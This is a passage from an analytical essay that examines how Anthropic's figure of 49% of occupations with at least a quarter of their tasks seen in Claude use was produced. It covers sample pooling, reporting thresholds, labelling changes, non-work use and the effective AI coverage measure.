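| September 2025 | 4–11 August 2025 | 1 million (Free and Pro) | Included | Claude Sonnet 4 |
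| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | 1 million (Free, Pro and Max) | 1 million | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | 1 million (Free, Pro and Max) | 1 million | Not named in the main text |

The August dates come from the names of the data files that Anthropic released with the September report. In its later charts, Anthropic labels the December 2024 sample "Jan 2025". Handa and colleagues used some conversations from January for a separate analysis of occupational skills, but not for the 36%.

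Anthropic does not list the samples it combined to get 49%, but the phrase "Combining across reports" suggests it used all four samples it had by then. The API records are probably not included, because in the same chapter Anthropic plots task coverage for individual occupations and defines it as the share of tasks that appear in Claude.ai use.

Anthropic could have pooled the samples by adding up each task's conversations across all of them and applying the threshold to the total, or by applying the threshold within each sample and then merging the lists of covered tasks. A footnote in the January 2026 report suggests that it merged lists, because it says that Anthropic, for privacy reasons, only ever analyses tasks with at least 15 observations. A task with eight conversations in each of two samples would then be missing from the pool.

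### Why the pooled figure could only go up

Suppose an occupation has 16 tasks and so needs four covered tasks to reach a quarter. In one sample, tasks A, B and C each appear in enough Claude conversations to count as covered. In another, tasks C, D and E do. Coverage is 3 out of 16, or 19%, in each sample, so the occupation doesn't count toward the figure for either one. Merging the two lists gives five covered tasks, A to E, which raises coverage to 5 out of 16, or 31%, and the occupation counts toward the pooled figure.

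This can happen without any increase in Claude use between the first week and the second. Workers may have stopped bringing it tasks A and B and started bringing it D and E. Or people may have brought it all five tasks at a low, steady rate throughout, and which three passed the threshold each time was a matter of chance. The pooled figure is the same in either case.

Once a task enters the pool, it stays there. For example, lesson planning would still count as a covered task in every later pooled figure even if teachers stopped using Claude for it. New data therefore can't lower the pooled figure as long as the lists of tasks and occupations stay the same. The pool behind the 49% presumably includes the December 2024 sample, which produced 36% on its own. If so, the result could not have been lower than 36%, however people used Claude in 2025.

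Every task covered in the November 2025 sample is also in the pool, so the figure for that sample alone cannot exceed 49%. Comparing single samples, the share of occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks covered rose by at most 13 percentage points between December 2024 and November 2025, and it could have stayed level or fallen.

All this depends on a fixed task list, but Anthropic may have begun to change its classification. A footnote in the March 2026 report says that one figure, the share of conversations about computer and mathematical tasks, uses the 2019 version of O*NET's occupation codes, while earlier reports used the 2010 version. Anthropic does not say whether it also recalculated the 49% using the 2019 codes. If it did, some occupations will have been split, merged or given different task lists, and the pooled figure could have moved in either direction even if people's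 use of Claude did not change.

### How repeated sampling picks up rare tasks

Suppose a task accounts for a constant 12 of every million Claude.ai conversations. It needs 15 conversations in a sample to enter the pool, and because samples vary randomly, it has about a 23% chance of reaching 15 in any one of them. The chance of missing in all four samples is 0.77⁴, or about 36%. The task therefore has about a 64% chance of entering the pool through at least one sample, even though people's behaviour has not changed.

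| Average conversations per million | Chance of passing in one sample | Chance of passing in at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 7% |
| 10 | 8% | 29% |
| 12 | 23% | 64% |
| 15 | 53% | 95% |
| 20 | 90% | Almost 100% |

These figures are based on a Poisson distribution for the number of matching conversations, the standard model for rare events that occur independently at a steady rate. They also depend on the samples being independent of each other, and they leave out the rule that the conversations must come from at least five accounts. In practice, one person may start ten conversations about the same task in a week, which makes the counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, although the account rule removes some of those cases.

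How much this adds to the pool depends on how many tasks are near the threshold. Anthropic says that use follows a power law, with a few tasks attracting enormous numbers of conversations and a long tail of tasks attracting very few. Suppose the number of tasks doubles each time the minimum rate is halved, so that twice as many tasks occur at least 10 times per million as occur at least 20 times. Four samples would then cover about 30% more tasks than one, with no change in behaviour. If each halving adds only about 40% more tasks, four samples would cover about 14% more.

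Repeated sampling would, at a rough guess, raise the share of occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks covered from 36% to a little over 40%. With 30% more covered tasks, an occupation would go from a little over 19% coverage to 25%, and the curve that Anthropic published in March 2025 shows about 40% of occupations with at least a fifth of their tasks covered. For the share to reach 49%, occupations with only about 15% of their tasks covered in December 2024 would have had to reach 25%.

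That estimate is crude because occupations with low coverage may have more rare tasks not yet seen, and real week-to-week changes in what people ask would add more tasks than sampling luck alone. Still, it suggests that luck accounts for some of the 13 points, but probably not all.

Anthropic dealt with a very similar problem in its productivity estimate. With a minimum of 15 conversations per task, the estimate would have jumped from 1.8 to roughly 5 percentage points a year. Fifteen conversations are 0.015% of the original sample of 100,000 but only 0.0015% of a sample of a million, so many more rare tasks would have counted. In a footnote, Anthropic calls the jump "a mechanical increase" and explains that it used a minimum of 0.02%, or 200 conversations, because this reproduced the earlier result.

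Anthropic describes no such adjustment for the 49%. It could have raised the minimum in proportion to the data, requiring 60 conversations across four samples of a million each. The task that averages 12 conversations per million would then have had about a 5% chance of counting, instead of 64%.

### The nearest thing to a like-for-like comparison

Anthropic has published one comparison of single samples. For the March 2025 report, it took a new sample of a million conversations and redrew the first paper's curve of task coverage across occupations. It found "generally a very similar curve" to the December 2024 one, with slightly less area under it. That area equals the average task coverage across all occupations, so average coverage had, if anything, fallen slightly. Anthropic suggested that the new sample was more concentrated on coding.

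Anthropic labelled the later sample with a newer model than the earlier one, and dropped the screening question that had removed conversations unrelated to any occupation. Keeping those conversations should, if anything, have produced more matches and higher coverage. Anthropic reports that the two approaches gave similar results.

Merging the task lists from these two samples would have produced a figure above 36%, unless the tasks new in the later sample brought no additional occupation up to the one-quarter threshold. Comparing that pooled figure with the 36% would have suggested growth over the two months, even though the single-sample curve barely moved.

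The January 2026 report gives no single-sample figure for November 2025. Goldman reported 44%, but that number does not appear in the web version of the report, so there is no good reason to treat it as the missing figure. The available counts of covered tasks are imprecise. The November sample covered "over 3,000" tasks, compared with fewer than about 3,900 (20% of O*NET's list) in December 2024. The number could have risen or fallen, but these counts do not suggest that a single week's conversations covered far more tasks in November 2025 than a year earlier.

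Outsiders could use Anthropic's released data to calculate a single-sample figure for each report, using the same edition of O*NET each time. The file of task percentages for early 2025 is slightly smaller than the one for December 2024 (435 kilobytes against 461). This is consistent with a small drop in the number of covered tasks, but file size also depends on the length of the task statements.

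A recalculation of that kind would remove the effect of pooling but not the effect of switching labelling models, because outsiders cannot relabel conversations they are not allowed to see.

### What else changed between the samples

Some of the rise may well reflect people bringing Claude a wider range of work. On Claude.ai, tasks from education and library occupations grew from 9% of conversations in the first sample to 15% in November 2025, while computer and mathematical tasks fell from a peak of 40% in March 2025 to 34%. The growth in education could have had a disproportionate effect on the 49% figure, because the many categories of university teacher share so many tasks.

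New features also changed what people asked for. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic linked the growth of two research tasks to features it had added that spring. Searching electronic sources and databases rose from 0.03% to 0.49% of conversations after Claude gained web search. Internet-based and library research rose from 0.003% to 0.27%, which Anthropic connected to its Research mode.

These changes are large and probably genuine, but they added nothing to task coverage. In a sample of a million, 0.003% is about 30 conversations, so even the rarer task had already passed the threshold, and its ninetyfold growth didn't affect the 36% or the 49%. The example shows how fast demand for a task can grow when Claude becomes better suited to it, and other tasks may have risen from below the threshold in the same way.

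The ten most common tasks made up 21% of Claude.ai conversations in the first sample, 23% in August 2025 and 24% in November 2025. Use therefore became slightly more concentrated while the pooled figure rose from 36% to 49%. Both can happen at once, because the top ten tasks can gain share while the remaining three-quarters of conversations spread over more of the thousands of other tasks. But the top ten's growing share is weak evidence against reading the rise as a sign that Claude use was spreading evenly across the economy.

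Because the sample size is fixed, more users would raise the figure mainly by bringing different kinds of work. A larger user base could also help a rare task meet the five-account minimum, since its conversations would be less likely to come from the same few people. The population that Anthropic sampled also changed somewhat, because the November 2025 sample included subscribers to Max, a plan Anthropic did not list in its descriptions of the earlier samples.

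Better models are another plausible cause, but their effect is difficult to isolate. People who find that Claude can now handle a spreadsheet or a long document may start bringing it tasks they used to do alone. Coverage did not rise in the March 2025 sample, which came from the days just after Anthropic released a more capable model, but eleven days may be too short for people to change their habits.

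Changes of labelling model are a bigger problem, because they can add covered tasks even if what people do hasn't changed. Anthropic used a different model for each of the four samples. When it relabelled the August 2025 conversations with the previous model, the share it classed as automation was 45% instead of 49%. Anthropic has not published a similar test for task labels, which require a choice among thousands of options rather than a handful.

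Pooling makes this problem worse when O*NET has two statements for nearly the same work. Suppose one labelling model assigns every conversation about checking invoices to one statement, and its successor assigns them all to a near-duplicate. Each sample has one covered task, but the pool has two. A similar shift may have happened between O*NET's two statements about modifying software to correct errors. In the September 2025 report, one grew from 2.5% to 3.8% of conversations while the other shrank from 4.8% to 2.7%. Both were too common to drop out of the data, so coverage did not change, but a rarer pair could have gone from one covered task to two.

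Mistakes accumulate the same way. If Claude wrongly matches 15 conversations to a roofing task in one sample, that task stays in the pool no matter how accurately later models label conversations.

### The February 2026 sample

The pooled figure stayed at about 49% when the March 2026 report added conversations from February, which is partial evidence that it had stopped rising. Almost all the tasks in the new sample had appeared in an earlier one. Anthropic found "many fewer novel O*NET tasks" than in the November 2025 sample.

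Some slowing was predictable, because each new sample can add only tasks that the earlier samples missed, and fewer of those remain each time. For the task that averages 12 conversations per million, a second sample raises the chance of entering the pool by about 18 percentage points, a fourth by 10 and a fifth by 8.

But that decline is gradual, and Anthropic describes a steeper one between November and February. If chance alone had been adding tasks to the pool, February should have brought only somewhat fewer new ones than November. This suggests that the November sample was unusual. People may have brought Claude a wider range of work than usual that week, or the switch to Sonnet 4.5 for labelling may have produced a one-off batch of newly matched tasks. Anthropic has not published the number of new tasks in each sample, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

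February may also have been unusual. The sample overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which Anthropic says brought many first-time users. Students in some countries were on winter break, and coursework fell from 19% of conversations to 12%. If tasks that students usually bring to Claude dropped below the threshold, a figure based on the February sample alone might have fallen, but the pooled figure would not have.

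The share of occupations plateaued even though use had become less concentrated. The ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of Claude.ai conversations in February, down from 24% in November. Anthropic attributes this partly to programmers moving from the app to Claude Code, whose traffic appears in the API data, and partly to growth in personal use.

A drop of five percentage points frees 50,000 conversations in a sample of a million. That would be enough to bring more than 3,000 previously unseen tasks to the 15-conversation threshold. Hardly any new tasks appeared, so the conversations went almost entirely to tasks that people had already been bringing to Claude. This is the best evidence that the tasks already seen cover nearly all the work that people take to a chat app. Coding conversations had not been crowding out many other tasks, and many of the tasks still missing describe physical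 work.

Even so, a plateau in this measure does not mean that the use of AI at work has plateaued. The figure does not rise when people use Claude more heavily for tasks already covered, or for more tasks in occupations already past one quarter. Work was also moving out of the app. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of API records matched to computer and mathematical tasks rose while the Claude.ai share fell. If the pool covers only Claude.ai, any new tasks that businesses gave Claude through the API would be missing from it.

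The February result is evidence against projecting the earlier rise forward. Treating the change from 36% to 49% as growth of 13 points in eleven months would imply a further rise of three or four points by February, but Anthropic found almost none.

### Sampling since June 2026

Anthropic introduced daily sampling for its June 2026 report. It now samples conversations at a higher rate, releases results by month, and combines ordinary chats with Cowork sessions. The report's main text does not update the share of occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks seen in Claude use, so the 49% from March 2026 is the latest figure.

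Continuous sampling should give a better picture of seasonal work. The earlier samples came from December, late February to early March, August, November and early February, so none included the US tax deadline in mid-April. Anthropic found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May. A rare bookkeeping or tax-preparation task could easily fall below the threshold in a week in August but be well above it in April.

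It also creates a new comparison problem. If a month's data contained two million conversations and the minimum stayed at 15, the task that averages 12 per million would average 24, and its chance of being covered would rise from 23% to about 98%. A monthly single-sample figure would then be higher than a weekly one for the same behaviour, even without pooling. To produce a figure comparable with the 36%, Anthropic would have to draw a million chats from one week, leave out Cowork, and label both that sample and the December 2024 conversations with the same model.

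## Who is using Claude, and for what

The 49% would not show how many occupations use AI even if Anthropic had drawn every sample in the same way, because Anthropic does not know what most of its users do for a living. Claude labels only the task, so a person planning their own diet can count toward the one-quarter threshold for dietitians, and a student's homework can count toward the threshold for teachers.

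### The user's occupation

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that it "can't conclusively identify the jobs" of the people making requests. The survey in the same report suggests that the task labels can differ greatly from users' real jobs. Managers made up 23% of the respondents whose usage Anthropic could examine, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers using Claude for things other than managing. If a restaurant manager asks Claude to repair the restaurant's website, for example, the conversation is counted under a web developer's task.

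The survey respondents were not typical of workers or even of Claude users, since Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions. But the gap between 23% and 4% is too wide for that alone to explain, and it means that a work conversation can be assigned to the wrong occupation as easily as a personal one can.

Researchers can avoid this problem when an employer supplies the job titles. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, links usage to the job titles in organisations' administrative records. Its population is narrower, because it covers only organisations that adopted the product and have usable records. Anthropic's survey is too small to measure task coverage this way. Its roughly 9,700 linked respondents would come to about 12 per occupation if spread evenly over 800 occupations, but about 30% of them worked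 in computing and mathematics.

### Work, coursework and personal use

Since the January 2026 report, Claude has also sorted conversations by purpose. Anthropic published the shares for November 2025 and updated two of them in March 2026. The February work share below is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%.

| Claude.ai sample | Work | Coursework | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 46% | 19% | 35% |
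| February 2026 | about 46% | 12% | 42% |

More than half of the conversations in each sample were for something other than work, but 74% of the API records in November were work-related.

The fall in coursework was partly seasonal. PPC Land reported a drop of 12 percentage points in countries where students were on break, compared with seven points overall. The growth in personal use may last longer, because it is linked to the arrival of new users. The newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year before the February sample. As Claude attracts more casual users, some tasks could pass the reporting threshold even if nobody used Claude for them at work.

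Personal use affects the task coverage of some occupations much more than others. When Anthropic classified conversations by what they produced, 82% of those producing database queries were for work, as were 80% of those producing marketing content. More than 80% of those producing recipes or creative writing were personal. Plans were split almost evenly, and the personal ones were often travel itineraries and workout schedules. People planning their own trips and workouts may therefore account for a good part of the task coverage of travel agents and fitness trainers, while personal use may add little to the coverage of occupations that involve writing database queries.

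Anthropic did not use these labels to calculate the 49% figure, though observed exposure, the measure it introduced in March 2026, does require work-related use. If a task has 15 conversations with the average November mix, about seven of them are for work. At that mix, requiring 15 work conversations would have much the same effect as raising the threshold to 33 conversations of any kind. The table applies the same arithmetic to two groups of requests that Anthropic describes in the January report.

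| Type of request | Share for work | Conversations needed to get 15 for work |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | 64% | about 23 |
| Average on Claude.ai | 46% | about 33 |
| Personal life management | 17% | about 88 |

Outsiders could calculate work-only task coverage for November 2025. According to Anthropic's documentation, the released data include the number of work, coursework and personal conversations for each task. The privacy filter also applies to each of these counts, so a task's work count should appear only if it includes at least 15 work conversations from five accounts, which is the threshold a work-only figure needs. The pooled 49% is harder to recalculate this way because the samples before November 2025 predate these labels.

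### What non-work use can show

To address a possible objection that homework and personal questions dominated their data, Handa and colleagues had Claude rate each conversation on separate scales for work, coursework and personal use. The work scale ran from "explicitly work" through "likely" and "possibly" to "non-work". Among conversations that passed the screening question, 23% were non-work, and coursework made up 5–10%, depending on how much confidence the researchers required.

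These numbers are not comparable with the later ones, which look much worse. The screening question had already removed conversations with no link to an occupation. The remaining 77% also includes conversations that were only "possibly" work, while for the later labels, Claude had to choose between work, coursework and personal use.

Handa and colleagues found that most of the non-work conversations still corresponded to an occupational task. Personal nutrition planning, for example, corresponded to the work of dietitians, and travel planning to that of travel agents. The researchers argued that the data are therefore useful for studying economic tasks, whether or not those tasks are part of a formal job. They added that wide access to help with professional tasks could significantly affect the professions concerned, even if the help is imperfect.

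Someone who plans a diet with Claude might otherwise have paid a dietitian. Dietitians would want to know about that competition even if none of them had ever used Claude, and leaving out all personal use would hide it.

But the same conversation could come from someone who would otherwise have looked in a magazine, or from a dietitian's patient who wants help following the advice. The first takes no business from dietitians, and the second might make their advice more effective. The log looks the same in all three cases. The argument supports the claim that people ask Claude for the kind of help dietitians provide, but not that dietitians use Claude, which is what readers will understand by "occupations using AI".

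Homework is an even weaker case. When a student asks Claude to explain photosynthesis, Claude does something a teacher or tutor might have done, but when a student hands over a set of geometry problems, Claude does the student's own work, which was never the teacher's job. Handa and colleagues found both kinds of request in their data. By November 2025, education and library tasks were the second largest category on Claude.ai, and Anthropic describes them as mostly help with coursework and review, along with preparing teaching materials. University teachers in different subjects share many task statements, so students' requests could have helped bring a whole group of teaching occupations up to the one-quarter threshold.

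Handa and colleagues do not always keep to the narrower claim. In their discussion section, they write that their approach reveals usage patterns "as they naturally occur in the workplace", and contrast it with surveys, which depend on what people report. Surveys do depend on people's memory and honesty, but they can also ask people what their job is and whether they used AI for it, which chat logs alone cannot establish.

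Novices' questions may also be counted as professional tasks. A first-time landlord asking what a lease should contain could be counted under the same legal task as a property lawyer checking an unusual clause.

### Worldwide conversations and US job descriptions

The samples come from users around the world, but O*NET describes American jobs. A task counts as covered even if every conversation about it took place outside the United States, so the 49% is not a figure for the United States.

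Anthropic found that coursework makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries, with the highest share in Indonesia. An Indonesian student's homework can therefore contribute to the task coverage of an American teaching occupation. Handa and colleagues warn that O*NET may also leave out occupations and tasks that matter in other countries. Those cannot lower the 49% because they are not in O*NET, but conversations about them may be counted under the nearest American task.

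Anthropic's data break tasks down by country, so outsiders could calculate a US figure. It would be lower partly because it would rest on fewer conversations. If a quarter of conversations came from the United States, a task equally popular everywhere would need about 60 conversations worldwide to reach 15 American ones. A fair US figure would need a sample of a million American conversations.

### Use that the samples miss

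All of this pushes the 49% up. The largest omissions push it down, and they matter most for use at work.

Neither the first paper's sample nor the November 2025 Claude.ai sample, which Anthropic calls "consumer data", includes business customers on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans. If an insurance company gives its claims staff Claude through an Enterprise account, their conversations don't count toward the 49%. They would count only if the staff used their own accounts, as some employees no doubt do.

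The pooled figure almost certainly also excludes API use. Anthropic defines task coverage by Claude.ai use and leaves it to future work to identify, from API data, which tasks businesses have built into their operations. In its companion post, Anthropic says that even the revised coverage measure, which builds on the original, assesses only tasks performed on Claude.ai.

Adding the API records would probably not change the figure much. According to the January report, API use covers a narrower range of tasks than Claude.ai use, and about half of it is coding. The records might bring some clerical occupations up to the one-quarter threshold, since office and administrative tasks make up 15% of API use compared with 8% of Claude.ai use. Excluding them matters more for the kind of evidence behind the figure, because an API record is much more likely to come from a business that uses Claude routinely.

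Anthropic's logs also omit work done with other companies' AI systems, so an accountant who uses only ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot does not appear in them. Handa and colleagues thought it quite likely that their sample differed from other providers' data, because the models, features and users differ. They suggested that fashion designers, for example, might use other systems because they may need images and Claude.ai produced only text. The data also exclude tasks too rare to pass the reporting threshold, which is a large omission if many specialised tasks attract only a few conversations a week.

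### Whether anyone used the output

Handa and colleagues used conversation logs, which don't show what people do with Claude's output afterwards. They could not see whether people copied code into a program, checked an answer against another source, took it as inspiration or ignored it. They therefore concluded that they could not judge how much of Claude's output people incorporate into their tasks.

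In the January report, Anthropic suggests that when Claude does data entry, it probably replaces work that a clerk would have done by hand. The effect on the job is much less clear when a conversation matches a teacher's task of giving a lecture, because the teacher still has to deliver it in person.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Task labels would not show these changes. If a company gives a paralegal's document review to Claude and has the paralegal meet clients instead, the logs may contain the review but not the change in the job. Because the interviewees all came from companies that had chosen Claude, the interviews cannot show how common such changes are across the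 economy.

Wide task coverage can also occur without a visible effect on the economy. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had reviewed 18 months of the company's research and seen no significant impact of AI in the United States. This is evidence against treating the 49% as the share of occupations AI has already transformed. It doesn't prove that people ignore Claude's output, since they could use it every day without any effect on employment.

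### Criticism from outside economists

*Who Uses AI?* (2026) makes the most direct outside criticism of usage logs as a guide to occupations. It argues that scores built from one platform's conversations confuse how applicable AI is to an occupation's tasks with how many people from that occupation use the platform. If programmers favour Claude and auditors favour another product, programming will score higher than auditing even if AI is equally useful to both. The scores also change when the user base changes.

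The paper wrongly says that Clio assigns each conversation to the task with the nearest embedding. Claude chooses the task using the task tree. This error does not affect the criticism.

The criticism about who uses Claude applies less to the 49% than to shares of conversations, because further use of a task makes no difference once it has passed the threshold. But who uses Claude still affects which tasks pass. In a fixed sample of a million conversations, more from occupations that Claude attracts means fewer from other occupations. The criticism also applies to the rise from 36%, since a wave of new users with different hobbies and jobs could add covered tasks even if nobody changed how they worked. The February 2026 sample suggests this effect is limited, because hardly any new tasks appeared even though many casual users had just joined.

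A second criticism is that the matching step assigns too many conversations to generic O*NET tasks. *Who Uses AI?* cites the economists Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher (2026), who found that this is why task shares based on chats differ from shares based on surveys of workers. The error could raise or lower the 49%. If 45 conversations belong equally to three specialised tasks and Claude puts them all under one general task, one task is covered instead of three. But if several occupations list that general task, all of them get credit for it.

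In *Working with AI* (2025), which shares its title with Anthropic's interview study, Microsoft researchers object to using occupation-specific tasks because such tasks make it harder to identify what AI can do across occupations. The researchers instead assign each conversation to every relevant O*NET work activity, a broader category that many occupations share. They also separate the user's goal from the AI's action. For the student with a question about photosynthesis, the goal is to learn and the action is to teach. Anthropic's task label records only the AI's action, so the student's question is counted as a teacher's task. The Microsoft method does not reveal the user's job either, but it makes this confusion easier to spot.

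The survey *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) says Anthropic's data provide some of the most detailed insights so far into how people use generative AI at scale. It also says that the approach has "important limitations" and that the data have had little impact on academic research because of restrictions on the public data.

Anthropic has conceded much of this and acted on some of it. In its January 2026 post, it acknowledges that it is "not always clear" how conversations correspond to changes in the real world. Its observed exposure measure requires use to be work-related, which excludes homework and personal questions, and in the 2026 survey it asks people directly about their jobs. It has also given outside researchers some access through a pilot in which three groups designed their own studies of aggregated Claude data. None of these steps changed how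 Anthropic calculates the 49% or added the users of other companies' AI.

### An upper or a lower bound

Whether the 49% is too high or too low depends on the claim it is supposed to support.

| Claim about at least a quarter of an occupation's tasks | Likely error in the 49% |
|---|---|
| People somewhere have brought these tasks to some AI system | Too low |
| People somewhere have brought these tasks to Claude | Probably too low |
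| The occupation's workers, taken together, use Claude for these tasks at work | Unknown |
| A typical worker in the occupation uses Claude for these tasks at work | Very probably too high |

The first two claims do not depend on who the users are or why they asked, so the main errors are omissions. The samples cover only a few weeks, leave out business accounts and drop rare tasks. The 49% is still not a strict lower bound, because Claude may have mislabelled some conversations and so added tasks that nobody brought to it.

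Task coverage combines the conversations of many people, so an occupation can reach the one-quarter threshold even if nobody in it uses Claude for a quarter of their own tasks. For example, one physical therapist might use Claude to summarise research and another to write a leaflet for patients. Both tasks would count toward the occupation, although each therapist used Claude for only one.

Most readers have the third claim in mind, and the 49% is neither an upper nor a lower bound for it. Non-work conversations and work by people in other occupations raise the figure, while leaving out business accounts lowers it. Anthropic has published nothing that shows which effect is larger. To find out, it would need to include Team and Enterprise conversations and link them to job titles, much as *How Organizations Use AI* does for ChatGPT.

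## Weighting tasks by success and working time

The 49% figure is based on task coverage, which doesn't account for how long each task takes or how well Claude does it. Anthropic's January 2026 report also includes a measure that accounts for both, called effective AI coverage. It is the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully.

### The formula

For each occupation, the researchers multiply each task's success rate by its share of working time, then add up the results:

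- Effective AI coverage = the sum, over all of an occupation's tasks, of success rate × share of working time
- A task's share of working time = (how long it takes × how often workers do it) ÷ the total of the same product for all the occupation's tasks

A task that has not appeared in Claude use has no success rate, so it adds nothing to the sum.

The table lists only the covered tasks of two invented occupations, a claims clerk and a site inspector. Each occupation has five tasks and a 40-hour week.

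| Occupation and covered task | Time per occasion | Times a week | Share of the week | Success rate | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk: entering claim forms | 15 minutes | 100 | 62.5% | 80% | 50 points |
| Inspector: writing reports | 2 hours | 2 | 10% | 70% | 7 points |
| Inspector: checking regulations | 1 hour | 2 | 5% | 80% | 4 points |
| Inspector: answering queries | 30 minutes | 4 | 5% | 60% | 3 points |

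One of the clerk's five tasks is covered, so the clerk's task coverage is 20%, below the 25% threshold. Three of the inspector's five tasks are covered, or 60%. But effective AI coverage is 50% for the clerk and only 14% for the inspector, who spends most of the week walking around building sites.

Most occupations should score lower on effective AI coverage than on task coverage because Claude does not always succeed. Its average success rate on Claude.ai was 67%. At that rate, an occupation with 90% of its tasks covered would score about 60% if those tasks took up 90% of working time. In Anthropic's chart of the two measures, most occupations with nearly all their tasks covered score lower on effective coverage. Anthropic takes this as a sign that even 90% task coverage need not mean a large effect on the job. That conclusion is reasonable, but the chart adds little support for it because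 occupations with so many covered tasks had almost no room to score higher.

Anthropic did not report what share of occupations have effective AI coverage of at least 25%, but it would probably be well below 49%. With a 67% success rate and working time spread evenly across tasks, an occupation would need about 37% of its tasks covered to reach 25% effective coverage. In the first paper's sample, 36% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks covered and 11% had at least half, so perhaps a fifth had at least 37% covered.

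The same calculation is harder for the pooled data because Anthropic didn't judge success before the November 2025 sample. A task that appeared only in earlier samples can count toward the 49% but has no success rate.

### How much of the week each task takes

Nobody has timed every task in every occupation, so Anthropic asked Claude to estimate the hours, using the method from its *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Given an occupation's name and full task list, Claude estimates how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each task. The researchers then convert the hours to shares, so the hours do not have to add up to 40. For example, Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs.

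Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on a different question by having it read the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software development tasks and estimate how long each would take. The rank correlation with the developers' recorded times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' own. Claude did well, considering that the developers were familiar with the code and it was not. But the test does not show whether Claude can estimate how a radiologist or a clerk divides up a week, and Anthropic describes those estimates as only approximate.

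Claude also tended to overestimate the time short tasks take and underestimate the time long ones take. If it does the same with weekly hours, an occupation's main task will get too little weight. Effective AI coverage would then be too low for occupations whose main task Claude does well, and too high for those whose main task it cannot do.

The frequencies come from O*NET's survey of workers, who choose from categories ranging from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". The researchers must convert each category into a number before using it in a calculation.

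Combining the hours with the frequencies could count frequency twice. Suppose a worker spends an hour each workday on correspondence and five hours every Friday on a report. Both take five hours a week, so they should have equal weight. But if the researchers multiplied those weekly hours by the number of times the worker does each task, correspondence would get 83% of the weight and the report 17%. Anthropic describes the weight as a task's share of working time "adjusted by how frequently the task occurs", but doesn't give the arithmetic. It may have avoided the problem by using the time a task takes each time it is done, but only the weekly estimates cover every task on an occupation's list.

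### Occupations that rise and fall

Data entry keyers fall just below the one-quarter threshold, with 22% of their tasks covered, but Anthropic places them among the occupations with the highest effective AI coverage. Claude has a high success rate at their most time-consuming task, entering data from source documents. They rank near the top for observed exposure, a later Anthropic measure that also weights tasks by working time.

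Radiologists and medical transcriptionists rise in weighted coverage because Claude does well at the tasks that take the most time in their jobs. For radiologists, those tasks are interpreting diagnostic images and preparing reports on them, and Claude has high success rates at both. Much of their other work is hands-on or administrative work that Claude cannot do, which keeps task coverage low but takes up less of their time.

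Microbiologists, by contrast, have lower coverage after weighting. Claude is used for half their tasks, but not for the most time-consuming one, hands-on research with laboratory equipment.

Teachers and software developers are also less affected than task coverage suggests, according to the post that accompanied the report. Coding is the most common use of Claude, but frequent use does not raise a task's weight, and Claude's success rate for software requests was 61%, below average. In its 2025 productivity study, Anthropic also found no meaningful use of Claude for some of developers' other duties, such as supervising programmers and coordinating system installation.

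These cases are a good argument for the weighted measure, because a count that leaves out data entry keyers and includes microbiologists is a poor guide to whose working day AI could change most. But when one or two tasks carry most of the weight, the score depends heavily on a few estimates. Anthropic used every task with at least 15 conversations. If Claude succeeded in 10 out of 15, the measured success rate would be 67%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%. That uncertainty could move an occupation's score by more than 25 points if the task fills 60% of the week, whereas errors of that size would partly cancel out across 20 equally important tasks.

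Another weakness of the radiologists' score is that its time weights describe how radiologists spend their working day, but its success rates come from anyone who brought similar requests to the Claude app. Some of those people may have been patients who wanted a scan explained in plain language. A good explanation for a patient does not show that Claude could read a day's worth of scans in a hospital, where missing a tumour is a serious error.

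### How Claude judges success

The success rates come from Claude's own assessment of each conversation as a success or a failure. To check these assessments, Anthropic compared them with a human researcher's ratings of a small set of Claude.ai conversations on which users had submitted feedback. For API records, it used internal and artificial data. Anthropic tried several versions of the question it put to Claude, and a simple one matched the human ratings better than a detailed one. Claude answered without writing out its reasoning first, because reasoning had not substantially improved the results.

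Anthropic gives no accuracy rate for this classifier. It describes its new measures as "directionally accurate", meaning that conversations with higher scores tend to be more successful, and warns against treating any of them as exact. That is enough to compare two kinds of task, but effective AI coverage also depends on how high the success rates are. If Claude judged 67% of conversations successful when only 50% were, the scores would be about a third too high.

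Claude was also largely grading its own work, because most of the sampled conversations were with Sonnet 4.5, the same model Anthropic used to classify them. A model that gets a tax rule wrong in its answer will probably get it wrong again when it assesses the conversation. The person who asked may not notice the mistake either, so their reaction in the chat is a weak check.

The average success rate was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API. Anthropic suggests that people do better in a chat because they can clarify what they want and correct mistakes. Part of the gap may also arise because each API record contains only one exchange, so one step of a job can look like a failure even when the whole job succeeds.

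Effective AI coverage uses the Claude.ai data. The average success rate is lower on the API, and if every task's rate were lower by the same proportion, every occupation's score would fall by about 27%. Neither platform's rate is clearly right for workplaces, because an employee who works through a problem with Claude resembles a Claude.ai user, while a company that processes invoices automatically is closer to the API case.

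Success rates also depend partly on who was using Claude in the week sampled. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about five percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about three points when the researchers compared people doing the same narrow tasks, and about four after they also accounted for the model, type of use and country. Experienced users may have learned to ask better questions. But early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before the sample was taken.

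### People choose what to bring

A success rate from real conversations covers only the work that people gave Claude. Anthropic points out that if users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the measured rate will overstate how often Claude would succeed across all the work it might face.

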